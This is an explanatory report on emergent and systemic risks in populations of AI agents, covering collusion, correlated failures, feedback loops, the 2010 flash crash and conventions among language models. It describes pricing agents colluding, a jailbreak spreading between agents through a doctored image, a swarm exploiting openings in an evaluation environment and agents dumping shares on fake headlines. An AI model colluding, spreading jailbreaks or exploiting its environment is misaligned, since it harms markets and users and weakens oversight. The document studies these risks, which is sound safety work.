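# Populations of AI agents as complex adaptive systems: emergent and systemic risks

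## How a group of AI agents can fail when each agent works

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, often over many steps. Most current agents pair a large language model with software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the result becomes input for the model's next step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that this loop separates an agent from an ordinary prompt because it lets the system change its approach when an attempt fails.

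A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another. The agents may all work for one company, handling insurance claims in sequence, or they may serve rival owners and interact in a market. In either case, every agent can pass its tests alone and the group can still fail. Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist of the Gradient Institute in Australia, said in a 2025 statement for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe as a whole.

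Complexity scientists call ant colonies, ecosystems and markets complex adaptive systems. Each has many interacting parts that adjust to one another without a central controller, and this adjustment produces patterns that nobody set any part to produce. John Holland, whose book *Hidden Order* (1995) did much to spread the term, described the parts as agents that act on rules and revise them with experience. Some multi-agent systems don't qualify, such as two scripts that pass a file back and forth, because neither adjusts to anything. An agent built on a language model can adjust even though the model's weights usually stay fixed after release, because it reads the outcome of each action and can do something different next time.

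*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole that none of its parts shows when viewed alone. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also requires that nobody could deduce or explain the behaviour from the single components. The looser definition is more useful for safety work. Someone who knows how the agents respond to each other can often predict the group's behaviour with simple arithmetic, but testing one agent alone doesn't reveal how they respond.

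Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails, not just one of its parts. The term comes from finance. Darius and colleagues note that it referred there to the possible collapse of an entire market or financial system.

### Three failures, sorted by what the agents are after

The most detailed account of the subject is still a Cooperative AI Foundation technical report that Hammond and colleagues published in February 2025. It sorts failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether the people who deployed them want them to cooperate.

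Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. To demonstrate it, the team trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Each copy had learned a good rule, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The team expects such failures to become less common as models get better at communicating, except when they have no time to do so.

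Conflict, in the report's broad sense, occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Overfishing is the standard example, and the GovSim benchmark reproduces it. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage a shared lake, a common pasture and a pollution problem, and even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

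The third failure, collusion, is cooperation in a setting where people want competition. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Afterwards, margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. These programs were far simpler than a language model. Software of this kind can arrive at high prices without anyone instructing it to, because high prices are more profitable.

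Behind the failures stand seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to any of them:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows what another does not, so it can mislead, or a bargain that would suit both falls through.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent or one link changes how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of developers and buyers about which agents to keep, favour traits that nobody wanted.
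- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops or become unpredictable.
- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or make promises so rigid that nobody can call them off, as with the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for automatic nuclear retaliation.
- Emergent agency: the group acquires abilities or goals that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers gain new openings. In one test a strong but guarded model and a weak but unguarded one, used together, produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, where either alone managed less than 3%.

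The report presents the categories as overlapping and not exhaustive. Complexity science is most relevant to network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency.

### Errors that travel and errors that coincide

Errors can accumulate as information passes from one agent to another. Hammond and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly, following a different style instruction each time (such as writing for teenagers or adding jokes), and answered the questions from the new text after every rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

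If accuracy fell at a constant rate, each rewrite kept about 94% of what the previous version still had right, and an editor checking a single rewrite might accept that. The measurement is out of date because GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and it is also skewed because an instruction to be funny is partly an instruction to drop facts. The experiment is a weak example of emergence, since nothing in the chain adapts to anything else and the report itself distinguishes emergence from accumulation. Small losses still compound when better models rewrite each other's work in a chain, but more slowly.

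The connections between agents can also change. If agents come to prefer dealing with other agents because they answer faster or cost less, a few AI systems may become more central to a network than anyone planned. The report mentions a harmless example from 2023, when bots meant to enliven an online forum mostly talked among themselves and sidelined the people.

Homogeneity, the similarity among agents that run on the same model, is probably a more serious problem. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it, so many agents with different names and owners may share the same weaknesses. This matters even when the model is good, as a small calculation shows.

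Suppose each of 100 agents fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the average number of failures is one. No agent fails on about 37% of occasions, five or more fail together on roughly one occasion in 300, and the chance that all 100 fail at once is effectively zero (0.01^100). If the agents are instead identical copies facing the same situation, so that anything that makes one fail makes them all fail, the average is still one failure, but all 100 fail together on 1% of occasions and none fail on the other 99%.

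| | 100 independent agents | 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fails | about 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all fail together | effectively zero | 1% |

A test of one agent gives the same 1% failure rate in both columns. The difference between the columns may not matter to a company whose agents each answer one customer's email, but it matters a great deal for a power grid that can lose ten controllers but not a hundred. Real copies fall somewhere between the columns, because they see different inputs and their outputs involve some chance. Even so, a correlation of only 0.1 between the failures of any two agents makes the variance in the number of failures about eleven times as large as it would be for independent agents. Anthropic's 2026 experiments with Claude agents provide some evidence of how alike such agents are in practice.

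Hammond and colleagues propose to diversify agents and the models underneath them, to watch for correlated behaviour, and to introduce new technologies and model updates gradually. The proposal makes sense for correlated failure. Their own driving experiment suggests that it has a price, though. The two models that failed 31 times out of 40 were the diverse pair, and the pair without special training did much better. What one would like is a population that errs in different ways but keeps the same conventions, and it isn't obvious how to get the one without giving up some of the other. (Language models can also form conventions among themselves, which complicates the matter further.)

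### Loops, cycles and chaos

A network describes which agents are connected, and its dynamics are what happens as those agents keep reacting to one another. The central idea in dynamics is the feedback loop, a process whose output becomes its own input and so amplifies or damps a change.

Suppose a disturbance of one unit hits a market, the agents' reactions produce a new disturbance g times as large, and the agents then react to that one in the same way. After n rounds, the disturbance is gⁿ units. After 50 rounds, it has shrunk to about half a percent of its original size if g is 0.9, but grown to about 47 times its original size if g is 1.08. Whether the disturbance fades or grows depends only on whether g is below or above 1, whatever the first disturbance was.

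In the simplest case, each agent adds a little to g. If every agent's reaction passes on 0.9% of the disturbance, then 100 such agents make g equal to 0.9, and 120 make it 1.08, even though no individual agent has changed. The owner of the 120th agent could test it for a year and find a mild, sensible reaction to price movements. Real loops do not grow forever, since money runs out or someone shuts the system down, but at machine speed 50 rounds may pass before a person notices the first. The 2010 flash crash is the usual example.

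In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other always charges 25% more. Each rule makes some commercial sense, but together they multiply the price by about 1.24 each round, so a $50 book passes $24 million in a little over sixty rounds.

A jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training) can spread from agent to agent. Xiangming Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single doctored image could spread one through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, going from one to a million would take twenty steps.

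Other systems neither settle nor explode. A textbook equation from population biology covers the main possibilities. Let x be the share of agents that use some strategy, and let the share in the next round be r times x times (1 − x), so that popularity attracts agents and crowding drives them off. When r is 2.8, the share settles at about 0.64. When r is 3.2, it cycles between about 0.51 and 0.80. When r is 4, it wanders without repeating, and two starting points that differ by one part in a million lead to unrelated paths after about twenty rounds. This behaviour is called chaos, and it makes the share unpredictable beyond the short run even though the rule contains no randomness. The abrupt switch from settling to cycling as r passes 3 is a simple case of what Hammond and colleagues call a phase transition, where a small change in conditions suddenly changes the behaviour of the whole system.

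Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns the value of its actions from rewards, reliably finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions, but several agents using it can cycle through strategies without settling. Cycles can also undermine carefully designed institutions. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so bidding one's true value is the best strategy, but automated bidders that adapt to each other can fail to settle on it. Theorists have also found chaos in many simple learning set-ups, and found it more often as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had observed it in frontier AI systems.

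### When the group looks like an agent

Emergent agency is the possibility that a group of AI agents has abilities and goals that no single member has. A termite colony, for example, builds mounds very well, although a single termite cannot build one and it would be odd to say it aims to. Supposing that the colony has this aim helps predict what it will do next. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal wherever doing so helps prediction, so they can set aside whether a group really wants anything.

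The report treats a group's capabilities separately from its goals. In its example for capabilities, one system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third works out how to synthesise them. Together they could design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. The example for goals is a set of moderation programs on a social network. Each program only raises engagement or filters out unwelcome posts, but together they steadily shift users' politics. Both examples are thought experiments. The report describes this discussion as quite speculative and reports no known example of collective agency among advanced agents.

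In *AI: the swarm is here*, published in August 2026, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli described a swarm of agents that had organised itself inside an evaluation environment. According to Baronchelli, the agents had no commander with a full picture of the operation. They had an objective, useful skills, an environment with exploitable openings, and a shared message board that made one agent's discovery available to all. Baronchelli calls this coordination, not an awakening, and it is evidence of collective capability more than of collective goals. The philosopher Christian List argues that firms and states are best understood as goal-directed agents, and in *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms*, Franklin and Rachman (2026) discuss with him whether the same idea could apply to multi-agent AI. If it does, the swarm would be an early candidate, but List's idea requires more than the ability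 to act together.

### What a taxonomy leaves open

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their risk factors are not specific to AI. People and companies also hide information and get caught in loops, but AI changes the form these problems take and the remedies available. They also acknowledge that their report takes a mainly technical view and leaves out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as greater robustness and help with cooperation, so it doesn't settle whether to build them.

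Another limit is that a taxonomy doesn't show how likely each risk is. Its case studies are chosen to illustrate categories, and a category with a vivid case may still be rare in practice. The report calls for new evaluations to find out how likely and how severe these risks are.

Darius and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, built on this map in December 2025. They acknowledge a large overlap with it, but they focus on harm to whole sections of society and add some risks, including those that arise when agents exit a system. They construct detailed scenarios, one about a smart electricity grid and one about social welfare, to trace how patterns such as herding among trading agents or implicit social scoring could arise. They also provide a graphical notation for such systems. In the grid scenario, differences between agents lead to chaotic market behaviour, which is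 another reason not to treat diversity as a cure-all. Scenarios like these describe coherent ways that harm could arise, but they aren't evidence that it has.

### Is it enough to align each agent?

Most technical work on AI safety concerns alignment in the narrow sense of getting a single AI system to act on the values and preferences of the person or organisation it serves. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that aligning each system will not keep a world of interacting agents under human control. It gives the example of a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the ten that carry on get the catch, so fewer may turn back next time. On this view, well-aligned agents will face competitors that are differently aligned or not aligned at all, in an environment without the law and reputation that restrain people. *Who governs the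 swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) agrees that it still matters whether one model behaves well, but considers that question too narrow.

Some alignment researchers expect nearly the reverse. They point out that in most stories of collective disaster, somebody deploys an agent that is less faithful to its owner because it is more capable, and that progress on single-agent alignment makes this trade less tempting. Faithful agents could also help their owners see a collective problem coming and negotiate a way out of it. People and institutions would still have the coordination problem they already have, but with better tools. Eric Drexler argues more narrowly that developers can prevent collusion fairly easily by restricting what agents share, from communication channels to training data. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few studies have tested whether safety schemes hold up against collusion.

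The fishing boat parable does not settle this. Ten of the boats ignored the warning, so the parable is partly about incomplete alignment, and Bariach and Law themselves call training safe agents essential. Baronchelli's swarm is ambiguous in the same way. If each agent was willing to exploit an opening it should have left alone, aligning each one better might have stopped the swarm.

The harder cases for the optimists are those where every agent does what its owner asked. Better alignment would lower the 1% in the example of the hundred copies, but the copies would still fail at the same time. It would not change g, which depends on how many agents react and how strongly, or resolve real conflicts of interest between owners. A sufficiently capable and faithful agent might notice such a problem and warn its owner, but fixing it requires someone who can change the group.

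The framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for the Australian government in August 2026 identifies who is in a position to act on each risk and describes the gap where nobody is, without recommending a policy. It sorts deployments by the minimum governance that the agents can be assumed to share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can test or change the combination as it likes. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment on agreed rules, and none can act alone on the whole. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. The tier makes a large difference to the proposal to diversify models. A bank can decide how many different models run its own claims system, and the members of a trading platform could write a rule on this into their agreement. On the open internet,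 the mix of models results from millions of separate purchases.

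## The 2010 flash crash and how far it resembles AI agents

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss over the next fifteen, with no news to explain either movement. Writers on multi-agent AI often cite this flash crash as a precedent. The trading programs involved were far simpler than today's AI agents, so the comparison needs some care, but the exchanges' records were complete enough for investigators to reconstruct the afternoon almost second by second.

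The standard account of the crash comes from staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). They published it on 30 September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It relies partly on an analysis of individual trading accounts that Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later published as *The Flash Crash* (2017).

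### Thirteen minutes in Chicago

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the index, or protect themselves against a fall, without trading the shares. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day, and all E-mini trading took place on one electronic exchange, run by CME Group in Chicago.

Prices had been unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

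The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds and rarely hold much. Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts this way, and those 16 did about a third of all trading on the three days before the crash. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought. At the same time, they sold matching shares and funds in New York, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

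The fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. They resold what they bought, often to one another. According to the staff report, in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

All this resale counted as volume, and the selling rule depended on volume. At a hypothetical volume of 10,000 contracts a minute, the rule would sell 900. If resale among fast traders raised volume to 40,000, it would sell 3,600, even though no new buyers had arrived.

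Whether trading volume settles depends on how many times the contracts are resold. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times before it reaches someone who keeps it. Because the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, a minute with volume V is followed by one with volume 10,000 + 0.09 × m × V. Volume settles at about 18,000 contracts a minute if m is 5, and at 40,000 if m is about 8.3. If m is above 11.1 (one divided by 0.09), volume keeps growing. Waddell & Reed chose the 9%, but m depended on the other traders, so testing the program alone would not have revealed it.

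By 2:45:28 p.m., the price had dropped 5.1% and the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME's system then paused trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, reported that the contract reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes. By 3:08, the price was nearly back where it had started.

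The prices of some individual shares were even more erratic. Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and Apple briefly traded near $100,000, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades occurred at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

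### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on the large seller, pointing out that its 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. The second figure proves little, because a program set to sell at 9% of volume will end up near 9% in any market, even one where most of the volume is contracts being resold. Net selling is a better measure. By Kirilenko and colleagues' count, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought as prices fell. The large seller's program alone had sold about 35,000. Fast traders and ordinary market makers together never held more than 6,000.

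Yet the program still had some 40,000 contracts to sell after the pause, and the price rose while it sold them. So a large sale that ignored the price was not enough to cause a crash. There also had to be a lack of buyers, and much of the dispute is about what caused it.

In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Fast traders tend to take the last orders at a given price just before the price moves. On the days before the crash, they accounted for about 34% of all selling into other traders' standing bids, but 55% of such selling in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. This speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds in a calm market, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buy orders faster. Shortly before the trading pause, the fast traders also rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they held.

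The published version is more cautious about causes. Its main finding is that the relationship between holdings and prices did not measurably change for fast traders during the fall, but did for ordinary market makers. This may be the most useful result for anyone interested in multi-agent systems, because someone monitoring the fast traders for a change in behaviour would have found nothing wrong.

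US authorities later alleged that Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, had helped cause the crash by spoofing, or placing orders without intending to fill them, to mislead other traders. According to the CFTC (2016), Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and the agency sought more than $38 million from him. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Bloomberg News, *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing*, 2020).

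Sarao's plea does not settle whether he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the orders as well as the trades, and found that orders as far from the market price as his had little or no relationship to later price movements. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, though they cannot rule out that some programs reacted to those distant orders and drove others away.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen look instead at the connections between markets. About a dozen US exchanges trade the same shares, and arbitrageurs keep their prices in line. Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that when arbitrage weakens, a large seller reaches only the buyers in its own market. Prices on different exchanges drifted apart seconds before the crash. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that, at the widest gap, the E-mini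 was offered at more than 1% below what buyers were bidding for a matching fund in New York. Arbitrageurs would normally have closed such a gap almost at once. Yueshen estimates that it cost the large seller, the main suspect in the crash, between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. He and Menkveld describe their evidence as suggestive in the underlying paper, a third one titled *The Flash Crash*.

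These explanations are mostly compatible. The staff's explanation, a sale made regardless of price in a market short of buyers, has the best support, and Sarao's orders have the least. A breakdown in arbitrage would help explain why buyers elsewhere did not step in.

### Why five seconds were enough

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far. CME's version detects chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. If a chain would move the E-mini more than six index points, the system stops matching orders, though traders can still enter, change or cancel them. An auction then sets a single reopening price.

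During the pause, nobody gains by selling a millisecond before everyone else, and buyers who withdrew as the price collapsed have time to notice that the contract is cheap. Because a delay of a few seconds does traders little harm, the exchange could pause trading without being sure that a crash was under way. CME's markets had 77 such pauses in 2010.

However, nobody can test whether prices would have recovered without the pause. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the matching New York fund arrived later and later as prices fell. The recovery began just after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the reporting system started to label the trades as late. They leave open whether the pause, the labels or both brought buyers back.

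A rough comparison is possible because the New York Stock Exchange also interrupted normal trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture within about five minutes of the futures pause. According to CME Group's account, those shares kept falling as orders went to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. CME has an interest in making its own pause look good, but the explanation is plausible. The E-mini traded on only one exchange, so its sellers could not send their orders elsewhere.

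### From trading programs to language models

Much of this carries over to AI agents. They can act faster than people can follow, and many respond to the same signals. The selling rule also resembles an instruction a sensible owner might give an agent, since it works well on most days and its danger depends on what others do. The loop ran between a slow seller and fast resellers with quite different aims, so a more varied population of programs would not obviously have prevented the crash.

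One difference is that the selling program followed a fixed rule and could not take account of its own effect on the price. An agent built on a language model could in principle recognise such an effect and stop, though the evidence so far is not encouraging.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) had three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) each manage a single shareholding. All three sold everything after one fake headline. They did so again when shown the forged press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then filled a simulated market with agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole holding in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

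A second test, which involved no deception, began with a simulated crash about as large as the one in 2010. The crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3% when 400 agents used a model that led them to sell as prices fell.

None of the 300 headline runs triggered the trading pause that US exchanges now apply to large stocks. Two other safeguards removed both effects: an order freeze that takes effect without waiting for the model to respond, and hard loss limits outside the model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none described such a freeze.

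Their simulation shows what happens if hundreds of agents make similar decisions, but that similarity is partly assumed. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, but their owners may use different models and give them different instructions. There is some evidence that agents do decide alike. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were only about as informative as 1.4 independent ones. By the usual formula for averaging, that implies a correlation of about 0.7 between their errors.

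*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) could help separate the effect of similarity between agents from other influences on prices. It covers 14 models, with some markets containing 20 copies of one model and others containing 24 agents split evenly between two models. Each agent is told to maximise its own earnings and is not told who the other traders are. Comparing the two kinds of market is a fairly direct way to test whether mixing models steadies prices, although two models trained on similar data may still behave alike.

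Financial authorities have similar concerns. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, listed market correlations among the main AI-related vulnerabilities in a November 2024 report. In mid-2026, according to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England publicly warned that autonomous AI agents might trigger a market collapse. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding (traders copying one another or moving together) by AI trading agents. These warnings concern what could happen, and the simulations are still the more direct evidence.

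### What a pause would need without an exchange

Most AI agents do not trade on an exchange. Agents that answer email, write software or negotiate contracts have no common price, so CME's six-point limit has no obvious equivalent for them. Someone would have to choose a substitute, such as a sudden rise in messages between agents or in identical actions by copies of one model. False alarms would probably be common, at least at first.

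Someone would also need the power to stop every agent that matters. A company that runs all of its own agents has that power in principle, but Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting their failures. Members of a shared platform could agree on a halt in advance. On the open internet, the closest thing to an exchange may be the company that serves a model to its customers, because it can suspend all the agents that rely on its service. When many agents depend on a few models, their failures coincide, but a few companies can also stop many of them. Those companies could not stop agents whose owners run downloaded models on their own machines, and work might move to those agents, much as orders moved between exchanges in 2010.

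Stopping also has to be safe. A trader who cannot trade for five seconds loses little, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them unusable. Some of what agents do is also harder to reverse than the absurd trades, thousands of which exchanges could cancel afterwards. An email, for example, cannot be taken back once someone has read it. It is also uncertain how long a pause should last. Five seconds was ample for the trading programs of 2010, but a language model may need longer to make one decision, and a person who has to work out what went wrong will need longer still.

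Badly designed safeguards can make a cascade worse. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders before 6 May to limit their losses. As shares fell, those orders triggered sales in a market with few buyers, which pushed some prices down further. For AI agents, too, a limit that blocks further action is probably safer than one that sets off a new action.

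## Shared conventions that arise among language models

The trading programs of 2010 affected one another only through orders and prices. Agents built on language models also exchange text, and a group of them can settle on conventions that nobody chose for it. A convention is an arbitrary choice that members of a group keep to because the others do, such as driving on the right. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, each model had learned its convention in training, and the mismatch between those conventions caused the trouble. Other researchers have studied how a group of models arrives at a convention without such training, and how many dissenters it takes to overturn one.

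### The naming game

Most of this work uses the naming game, which Luc Steels devised in the 1990s and Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues later simplified. Each agent keeps a list of words for some object, empty at the start. At every step, a random speaker says one word from its list to a random listener, or makes one up if the list is empty. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. Although agents interact only in pairs, the whole group ends up with a single word. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), the number of conversations needed to reach agreement grows as N^(3/2) for N agents, so a group four times as large needs eight times as many.

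*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, *Science Advances*, May 2025) replaced these simple agents with language models. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model played in random pairs. Both players chose at the same time from the same ten letters, and each gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a two-player game and listed the agent's last five interactions. It did not mention a population, and there was no reward for agreement across the group. The study used four models, all from before 2025, namely Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

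At first, most pairs failed to match. Several letters were about equally common for a while, and then one quickly became dominant. Groups running on three of the four models settled on one letter by round 15, where a round gives every agent a turn or two on average. Groups running on Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters, but these checks used only Llama 3.

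### How an even choice becomes a lopsided result

Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, although all were equally good. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. Yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. This is collective bias, a group's tendency to favor one of several equally good options.

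After one interaction, the agents mostly followed a simple rule. They repeated their letter after a match (99.4% of the time) and switched to the partner's letter after a mismatch (97.3%). Across all histories, the chance of M on the second choice was 48.7%, still statistically even. (The journal version misprints one of the underlying figures as 0.0951. It should be 0.951, as the average confirms.)

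This rule alone cannot produce a consensus. When a Q player meets an M player, each switches to the other's letter, so the number of agents on each side stays the same. The outcome depends on how agents respond to longer histories, and there the two letters stop being interchangeable:

| The agent's last two interactions | Its next move | Probability if that means M | Probability if that means Q |
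|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, switched, failed again | Return to the first letter | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Matched, then failed with the same letter | Switch | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Failed, switched, matched | Keep the new letter | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Matched twice with the same letter | Keep it | 0.999 | 0.989 |

An unbiased agent would have the same number in both columns. Averaged over these eight histories, the chance that an agent picks M on its third choice is 56.3%, and agents that have failed twice account for almost four-fifths of M's lead. From then on, agents meet M more often, so choosing M produces more matches, which increases its lead further.

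Nobody has explained why Llama 3.1 treats mirror-image histories so differently. The order of the letters in the prompt is not the cause, because the software shuffled it every time. The extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant is not the cause either. In the supplement, Ashery and colleagues report that the raw version, choosing between two random strings, already picked one of them 63% of the time on its second choice.

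The effect also varies considerably between models. Single Llama 3 agents leaned very slightly towards Q, but all 40 of their groups chose M. Llama 2 groups chose M in 36 of 40 cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups in only 26 of 40. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, so the evidence of collective bias in Claude on this pair is weak.

Because letters carry no social meaning, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) repeated the game with pairs of words that do. On their own, agents of all four models were about equally likely to pick "her" or "his". In groups, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 converged on "his". Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured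 "gay".

Flint and colleagues also found that larger groups are more predictable. In small groups, a few chance matches at the start can decide which word wins. In large groups these chance effects average out, and above a certain size, every group that converges settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A company that tested 20 agents could therefore see mixed results and conclude that there was no bias, then deploy 20,000 and get the same word every time.

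### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Critical mass is the share of committed members needed to overturn a group's convention. To measure it, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other letter. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that made the rest of the group switch.

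| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Both ends of the range from 2% to 67% need careful interpretation. The 2% figure represents one agent in a group of 48, in a test with a shorter memory and only three runs. The 67% figure is a majority. For every model except Llama 3, a group also counted as having resisted if it had not flipped within 30 rounds, even if it would have flipped later. Experiments with people have put the share needed to flip a group at about 25%.

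The zero for Llama 3.1 means that its groups abandoned Q even without any committed agents. Llama 3 groups stayed on Q indefinitely if undisturbed, but one committed agent was enough to move them off it. An operator who watched such a group for a month would see no change, and could not tell from this how easily an attacker could change the group's convention.

### Did the models already know the game?

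Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. The first is that the experiment's code limits agents to the last word they matched on, so it is trivial that they repeat it. The second, more serious objection is that the models were probably trained on the literature on coordination games and may be reproducing its results. To check this, Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how it would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less good at predicting that everyone would converge.

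In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that paring down to one word after a match is a standard part of the naming game, and that it can hinder wider agreement because different pairs settle on different words. This is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but the original paper contains a better one. By its description, the prompt offered every letter at every turn, and agents occasionally changed letter after a match, so most of the repetition came from the models, not the code.

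In their reply, Ashery and colleagues make several arguments about training data, some stronger than others. When they asked models whether they faced one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. A model that followed only the textbook advice for two players would stick with its first successful letter, and the group would stay divided. This is good evidence that the models were not reciting a known result about populations. A milder objection remains, which is that models may have learned from their training data to match whatever a partner did recently, and that this habit produces a consensus when partners keep changing. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that a rule of roughly this kind describes the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash well. Ashery and colleagues accept that prior knowledge may play this role and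 do not consider it a problem.

They also argue that if models were following a script that ends in consensus, committed minorities could not have broken that consensus. This shows that agents respond to what they see, but an agent that had read a textbook and wanted to match its partner would switch too. Llama 3.1's departure from Q is harder for Barrie and Törnberg to explain, since no textbook recommends leaving a convention that works. Collective bias is even harder to explain, because the literature doesn't say that M should beat Q, and the favoured word differs from model to model.

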